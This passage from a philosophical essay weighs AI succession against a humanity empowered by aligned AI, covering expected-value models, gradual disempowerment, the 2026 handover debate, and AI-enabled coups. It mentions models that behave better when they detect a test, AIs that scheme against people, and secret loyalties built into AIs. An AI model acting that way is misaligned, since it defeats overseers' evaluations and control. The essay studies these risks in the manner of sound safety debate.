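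Barnett distinguishes caring about existing people from caring about the human species, and considers the second a prejudice. He argues that an asteroid could end civilisation, whereas a civilisation would carry on if AIs replaced humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that caring only about existing people gives no reason to protect later generations from climate change. Many people would prefer to give the living extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

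Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers a way to set the weights. Each being's wellbeing w counts in proportion to its connectedness c, which measures how much of a person's or community's distinctive pattern of memories, relationships and projects it carries. The value of an outcome is

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ.

If every c is 1, this is the total view. Hendrycks argues that the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human's, because the machine has no ties to the city. In his preferred version, beings that carry the same information share the weight given to it. If identical AIs are the only carriers of a tenth of the pattern, their combined weight is a tenth, whether there are a thousand or a hundred trillion of them. On this view, replacing humanity with a vast number of similar AIs would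 achieve very little.

The formula implies, however, that a hundred trillion identical AIs in agony would count for no more than one. It also allows a community to discount outsiders because they are outsiders, which is how many communities have excused slavery. Hendrycks gives a good account of why a mayor should be loyal to a city, but a much weaker one of how to treat beings that have no community of their own.

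On a view that gives weight to rights, it would be wrong for AIs to take power by force, however happy they would be afterwards. Shiller's voluntary version might be permissible, since it makes nobody die early or go without children. AIs would have rights too if they are persons, so it would also be wrong for an AI-empowered humanity to rely on billions of servants like Klara. Schwitzgebel would allow an exception if building one safe and aligned superintelligent person were the only way to save humanity, but he doesn't propose running an economy this way. People who had already created such servants would have to free them and treat them as equals. AIs might then succeed humanity through elections, as Bentham's Bulldog's point about voting implies.

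## Whether an AI-empowered humanity can be reached and can last

An AI-empowered humanity is an alternative to succession only if people can bring it about and sustain it. They would have to align highly capable AI and then continue directing it for as long as they wanted to keep the choice of a successor open. Successionists can doubt that humans will manage either, and some of their opponents doubt it too.

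### How reliable alignment is

AI companies can make their models behave well most of the time, but they can't yet be sure why a model is behaving well. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites an Axios report in which more than two dozen people who knew of discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that employees had begun to ask whether some of the companies' more capable internal models could safely be released at all.

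In early November, Anthropic said it would be unsafe to let Claude develop the next frontier model without substantial human supervision and understanding, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). Teslo (2026) notes in *Building an unpopular world* that the company's head of alignment has put the chance of human extinction above 10%. So the people who know these systems best expect alignment to be possible but are far from certain of it.

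### Building a worthy successor on purpose

A developer who doubts that alignment will work would face some of the same problems in building a worthy successor. The successor might seem easier to build because it wouldn't have to obey anyone, but it must have good aims. Its builders would have to decide what those aims are, train the AI to have them and check that it does. An AI that behaved well only because it suspected a test could fool them too. Successionists can avoid this work only if they would welcome any AI that prevailed, which Faggella would not.

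It isn't obvious whether an aligned AI or a good successor is harder to build. An aligned AI has to accept correction from people who know less than it does, even as the gap widens, whereas a successor only has to be good. There may also be many kinds of good successor, which would make it easier to build one. On the other hand, people can correct an aligned AI whose aims are slightly off. A successor's aims must be right, or at least open to improvement, before it takes power, and nobody can observe how it behaves with that much power until it has it.

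Let E be the value of an AI-empowered humanity, S the value of rule by a worthy successor, and M the value of a failed attempt at either. If an attempt to align AI succeeds with probability p, and an attempt to build a worthy successor succeeds with probability q, the two attempts are worth

pE + (1 − p)M and qS + (1 − q)M.

Suppose E = 110, S = 100, M = 20 and p = 0.6. Trying for an AI-empowered humanity is then worth 66 + 8 = 74. Trying for a successor is worth 20 + 80q, so succession wins only if q exceeds 0.675. In general, if S is greater than M, q must exceed

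p(E − M) ÷ (S − M).

A successionist therefore doesn't have to show that succession would be better than an AI-empowered humanity. If q were 0.8, trying for a successor would be worth 84, which is 10 more than trying for an AI-empowered humanity, a better future that is harder to reach. But the successionist has to explain why people would be so much more likely to succeed at making an AI that deserves to rule them than at making one that serves them.

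The two kinds of failure may not be equally bad. A failed successor could be worse, because the people who built it would have meant to give it power and might have left themselves no way to take it back. If a failed successor were worth 0 and a failed attempt at aligned AI were still worth 20, succession would win only if q exceeded 0.74. If a failed successor were worth −50, q would have to exceed about 0.83. But an AI that almost shared human aims could do terrible harm too, for example by keeping people alive forever in conditions it wrongly treated as good for them. If failed attempts at aligned AI were worth −50 on average and failed successors 20, succession would win if q exceeded 0.325.

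People may also get a second try. Suppose they discover half of the failed attempts at aligned AI early enough to shut the system down and try once more with the same odds. The overall chance of success then rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and succession is now the better option only if q exceeds 0.81. Testers could also catch some bad successors, but only before the handover.

If an aligned AI is to help design the successor, q can't be higher than p, because the first project has to succeed before the second can begin. By the handover, people would already have an AI-empowered humanity and would be risking it on the chance, s, that the successor turns out well. With E at 110 and S at 100, no value of s would justify the handover. With E at 95, s would have to exceed about 0.94. So Bentham's Bulldog's plan, which requires strong evidence of alignment before any handover, needs either S to be much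 higher than E or near-certainty that the successor will turn out well.

### How delegation could end in succession

Even a humanity that has aligned its AI might lose control of events without ever deciding to give it up. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what humans want through ordinary incentives, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It might happen like this:

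1. A company lets AI make some of its decisions, because AI makes them faster and more cheaply.
2. Its rivals do the same or lose customers. Governments and armies do the same for fear of other countries.
3. Human approval becomes the slowest part of the process. Managers start to approve decisions in batches, then check a sample, then look only at those that have gone wrong.
4. Companies need few workers, so people can no longer win anything by going on strike. Governments tax AI companies instead of wages and need few human soldiers or officials, so they have less reason to please their citizens.
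5. AIs produce most of what people read and watch, and shape the opinions that people might have used to resist.
6. People still vote and sign documents, but whatever they choose, events go much the same way.

The pressure in the third step can be very strong. If a company makes a thousand decisions a day and each takes an hour to review, it needs 125 reviewers working eight-hour days to check them all. A rival that checks 1% of its decisions needs one or two. Full review might prevent an occasional disaster, but the rival's lower staffing costs let it undercut the first company every day.

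Humans could be gradually disempowered even if every AI is perfectly aligned with the company or ministry that runs it, just as every crew in a fishing fleet may obey its captain while the fleet destroys the fishery. Aligning individual AIs, difficult as it is, therefore doesn't guarantee that humans will go on setting the aims of their civilisation. Chin and colleagues also describe an account by Adam Bales in which AIs could disempower humans by domination, by incapacitation (undermining people's power to get what they want) or by disenfranchisement (playing the main part in deciding humanity's future). Gradual disempowerment could produce disenfranchisement without domination.

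The early steps are already visible in AI development. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, 凤凰网 reports. By September the figure was over 90%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). An OpenAI employee who posts as roon has observed that organisations converge on giving more of themselves to AI, whatever they set out to do. But engineers who let a model write code can still choose what to build, so this is not evidence that the later steps will follow.

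People may not notice that they have lost influence, because they can keep getting what they asked for long after they lose the power to change what they get. A wealthy population with excellent AI doctors and no influence over policy would meet many of its goals. It would lose these benefits only if the AIs or their owners stopped providing them.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that much of this delegation will be hard to avoid, because refusing to defer to AIs on more and more decisions will become uncompetitive and humans will be unable to control sufficiently capable systems anyway. It proposes letting AIs do virtually all the work of building better-aligned successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. It recommends starting with AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, and only if those AIs aren't scheming against people.

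Having each generation of AI align the next might be the safest way through a dangerous period, but errors could build up. If each generation had a 98% chance of passing on the right aims, the chance that twenty handoffs all went well would be about 67%. The odds improve if each generation can find and repair the last one's mistakes, or if humans can still step in to do so.

Unlike fish, people could measure how much influence they still have, limit what AIs may decide and strengthen human institutions, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. AIs that work for them could warn them where events were heading and help rivals agree to slow down. Such agreements would have to cover nearly everyone, because a country that kept humans in every decision would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

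Humans would also have to stay in control. If the chance of losing control for good were 1% a year, they would have only a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. At 0.1% a year, they would have a 90% chance of keeping it for a century but only a 37% chance for a thousand years. For a 90% chance of completing a thousand years of reflection before settling the galaxies, humanity would need to reduce the risk to about 0.01% a year.

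This affects the choice between the two attempts. Suppose humans have only a 50% chance of keeping control after alignment succeeds, and a disempowered humanity is worth 40. The expected value of having aligned AI then falls from 110 to 75. With p still at 0.6 and M at 20, attempting alignment is worth 53, and attempting succession is better if q exceeds about 0.41. So a successionist who grants that alignment will probably work can still argue that human rule is too fragile to be the right comparison.

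### The handover debate of late 2026

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, an essayist with a large following in Silicon Valley, published "Against Against Handover". According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a technology investor's newsletter, Alexander distinguishes two views that critics often confuse. Successionists think AIs should rule the Earth even if that means overriding human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve those interests. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism.

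The two views differ in motive, but both could end with AIs deciding the long-term future, which would amount to AI succession. The motive still affects how good the result is, because an AI that people have aligned would presumably look after them, while one that cared only about its own projects might not.

Alexander discusses five versions of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the last, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Alexander seems to favour this version, according to Teslo (2026) in *Handing over humanity*, the best-known reply to him.

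One argument for the God version is that it would end the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. A single ruler would have no rivals and could forbid anyone else to start a race. Parekh prefers billions of AIs working for eight billion people. That would spread power more widely, but having billions of AIs work for competing employers also leads people to delegate more than they meant to.

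Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, doesn't see how people could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. She asks what democracy would mean under it, and at what point most of humanity would have consented. Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She had been living in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote this, which is a poor basis for a percentage, but her account of people's reasons is more informative. Someone building AI at a large company told her that handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. He was comparing S with M because he had already given up on E.

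Alexander's condition that the AI be fully aligned may also undermine his conclusion. If most people want to govern themselves, an AI that truly did what they wanted would hand much of its power back. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), an essay against handover, Jack Despain Zhou hopes for this outcome if other people do give the machine control. The AI might instead conclude that people would prefer its rule if they thought for longer, and then nobody could make it reconsider. Zhou's deeper objection is that there is no single human will for an AI to carry out. He argues that each person is a coalition of competing wishes, so perfect alignment is impossible, and that a permanent settlement would create permanent losers who would be right to reject it. This is a strong argument against giving one AI authority over everyone, but a weaker one against alignment in general, since employees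 do useful work without being perfectly aligned with their employers.

On 25 November Axios reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he argued no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up self-determination. According to 凤凰网, he added that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks wisdom alone gives a ruler the right to rule, since people have long made that claim for kings.

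Amodei suggested limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs with little human involvement. He also distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. The distinction is sound for any one task. But gradual disempowerment consists of handing over many such tasks, and a company or government could automate them one at a time without choosing to let AI govern.

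Amodei's disavowal didn't satisfy his critics. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) cites a 2023 company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Lovely's main complaint is that no one voted to build machines that replace people, whatever Amodei says about democratic oversight. The slide is weak evidence of what Amodei believes because he may not have approved the presentation, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Being Against Handoverism*. Mowshowitz also finds the disavowal consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

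Rival executives also opposed handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta said that people should not accept handing society to AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. He has a point, since a company's opposition to handover means little if the company is automating work as fast as everyone else.

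### The plan not to build superintelligence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks none of these companies has a real alternative to handover. In his view, every other proposal he has seen either involves something worse or would not last long. The only exception he allows is not building superintelligent AI.

He uses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, to show the difficulty. Barak wants people to stay in control by monitoring AIs and keeping aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones, so that no misaligned AI becomes capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks that on the present path humans will quickly lose control. His plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

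If Mowshowitz is right, an AI-empowered humanity with superintelligence would not remain an option for long, and people should stop comparing succession with it. They might still have an AI-empowered humanity with less capable AI, giving up some of the technology gain for better odds of success. In the first example, trying for superintelligent aligned AI was worth 74. Suppose people had a 95% chance of keeping more limited AI under control, and failure were still worth 20. Limited AI would then be the better choice if success with it were worth more than about 77 out of a possible 110. AI that cured most diseases and answered most scientific questions might be worth that much to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. For a total utilitarian, its value would also depend on whether it could build the probes and the digital minds.

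Mowshowitz's claim is hard to test, because it rests on the failure of every plan he has seen. It also leaves open how to stop everyone from building superintelligence, which requires much the same agreement between rivals as a cap on progress. But stopping at a known level of capability may be easier to verify than staying in control of systems that keep improving.

The public might support an AI-empowered humanity. The polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as success. Teslo published the main results on 28 November.

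| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% opposed, 20% in favour, 15% unsure |
| Who should make major decisions | 68% wanted humans to make all of them |
| A future run by AI | 67% viewed it negatively |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% rejected it |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% opposed |
| A button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
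| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% wanted none to exist |

A handover in the near future would lack the consent of most Americans. The results can't show whether it would be good for them. People's views of such distant possibilities may also depend on wording. For example, answers to the two questions about a world run by AI differ by eight points.

The poll also raises problems for supporters of an AI-empowered humanity. Many versions of that future would have little paid work for humans, and most respondents don't want that. A majority would stop AI where it is, so their favourite future may be close to unaided humanity, or to humanity with the AI it had in November 2026. Most respondents also opposed giving AIs any legal rights, which suggests that a democratic humanity might treat digital minds badly. Human consent wouldn't justify that treatment if the AIs turned out to be moral patients.

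### Telling empowerment from succession

If people can move gradually from one future into the other, they need a way to tell which one they are in. The law may not help, because a parliament could keep all its formal powers while AIs made every decision that mattered. Three tests would be more useful.

One question is who sets the aims. One way to test this is to ask whether the course of events would change if people came to want something different. The test should cover how people form their wishes as well as whether AIs carry them out, since the wishes may come from AI advisers.

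A second test is whether people can in practice overrule an AI, replace it or take back powers they have given it. A government that could switch off its AI only by cutting off food and electricity would fail. Regular practice might help. A country could run its courts or its power grid without AI for a few days a year to find out whether it still can, much as a hospital tests its emergency generators.

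The last test is whether people understand the decisions. Altman warned the United Nations Security Council in September that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People don't have to follow every step, but to use their power to set aims and reverse decisions sensibly, they have to understand the main options and what each would probably lead to. Failing only this test isn't succession, but it is a warning that people may soon fail the other two.

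The tests give different results for Alexander's five versions, at least if the names have their usual meanings. A Kemalist AI would presumably resemble the Turkish army in the decades after Kemal Atatürk, which saw itself as the guardian of his principles and removed elected governments several times. In political philosophy, a night watchman is a state that protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

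| Version | Who sets the aims | Who can reverse decisions | Who understands them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | People, within fixed principles | People, unless the AI thinks they have broken the principles | People, if the principles are clear |
| President Claude | The AI, within limits set by voters and the law | Voters, if elections stay free and the army obeys them | Mainly the AI and its human advisers |
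| Parliament of Angels | The AI members, or whoever chooses them | Whoever can dismiss the members | People, if the AIs debate openly and in plain terms |
| Night Watchman | People, except where they threaten others | People, except on security | People, for most decisions |
| God | The AI | The AI | The AI |

God clearly counts as succession, even if the AI is kind. President Claude could be a form of AI-empowered humanity if voters could remove it, though a president that could out-argue every rival candidate might never lose an election. The Parliament of Angels is closer to succession unless humans choose its members and can dismiss them.

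Under the Night Watchman, people would keep control over nearly everything in their own lives. It could prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, which would remove much of the pressure to delegate. But whoever has the final say on security can decide what counts as a threat, and if the watchman could classify a campaign to replace it as a threat, it would be the ruler. If people could change its instructions, even by a slow procedure that required a large majority, humans would still govern and the watchman would serve as their police.

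### Which humans hold the power

It isn't enough for only a few people to pass the tests. A dictator whose AI obeyed every order would set the aims and could reverse any decision. Humans would technically be in charge, but most would have no more say than under AI rule. Chin and colleagues make a similar point that control always depends on which group one is asking about, so one group can be in control while another has lost it.

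*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could staff the army and the civil service with AIs loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into AIs that seemed to serve everyone. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that was good at what a coup requires. Until now, a would-be dictator has needed thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some have refused. Loyal AIs would not refuse, so successful alignment could make this danger worse.

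Davidson and colleagues also consider a coup without military force, in which an elected leader uses AI to gradually dismantle the checks on power. They recommend rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and dividing power so that other groups can stop any one group from taking control. For example, an AI might refuse to help anyone illegally remove a court's powers, even on orders from the head of government. This would make it less obedient to the leader but better aligned with the public.

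The comparison of p and q changes if aligning AI sometimes leads to tyranny. Suppose p is still 0.6, but in a third of the cases where AI is aligned, a small group seizes power and produces a future worth only 30. The attempt to align AI is then worth 44 + 6 + 8 = 58 instead of 74, and succession is the better choice if q exceeds 0.475. A successionist may also fairly point out that a kind AI would probably be a better ruler than the sort of person who stages a coup.

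But people who would use an aligned AI to seize power might also corrupt a successor. Only a few people would write its values, and if they gave it a secret loyalty, the public would hand power to them while believing it had chosen an impartial ruler. Safeguards strong enough to prevent this, such as outside inspection and shared control of the project, would also make a coup with aligned AI less likely. So the danger of human tyranny lowers q as well as the value of E. This danger would favour succession only if the successor's builders were unusually trustworthy or closely watched, but then the same people could build aligned AI for everyone.

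### Who still counts as humanity

People might pass all the tests by changing themselves. If they can't understand what AIs decide, they could expand their minds until they can. But human biology changes far more slowly than AI, so people would have to slow AI down, connect their brains to computers or upload their minds. The more they relied on computers, the less clear it would be that humans were still in charge.

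In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a conflict between Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines, and Terrans, who want to prevent it. A third group, the Cyborgists, hope to avoid the choice by adding artificial parts to their own brains and becoming godlike themselves. De Garis thought the artificial part would eventually outgrow the human part so completely that Terrans would see a Cyborgist as just another machine.

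Torres takes much the same view of the people running AI companies today. Altman, for example, has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, though he isn't a successionist. In Torres's terms, those who want enhanced people and ordinary humans to live side by side hold the coexistence view, and those who want ordinary humans to disappear hold the replacement view. Torres expects the coexistence view to turn into the replacement view, since ordinary humans would be in the way.

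This conclusion is too strong. Many people spend money on relatives, nature reserves and old buildings that are of no use to them, and keeping every human alive would take a tiny share of a spacefaring civilisation's resources. But Torres is right that people without power depend on the goodwill of those who have it. Ordinary humans would be in this position under enhanced rulers as well as under AIs, for the same reasons as in gradual disempowerment.

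Whether enhanced people count as humanity depends on why one wants humans in charge. Someone who cares about option value needs rulers who will judge a possible successor well. An upload who remembers her human life, keeps most of her values and thinks more clearly might do this better than she did as a human. Someone who, like Panickssery, cares about their own kind may accept small changes that each generation endorses but refuse to call the upload human. Someone who cares about self-government will ask whether everyone was free to refuse the changes, which is doubtful if people who refuse can no longer earn a living.

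An enhanced minority that ruled without everyone else's consent would be hard to distinguish from AI successors, except by ancestry. One way to decide whether such a future still belongs to humanity is to check whether unenhanced people could still help set its aims, reverse decisions that harmed them and get explanations they could follow. If they could, they would have what an AI-empowered humanity is supposed to give them.
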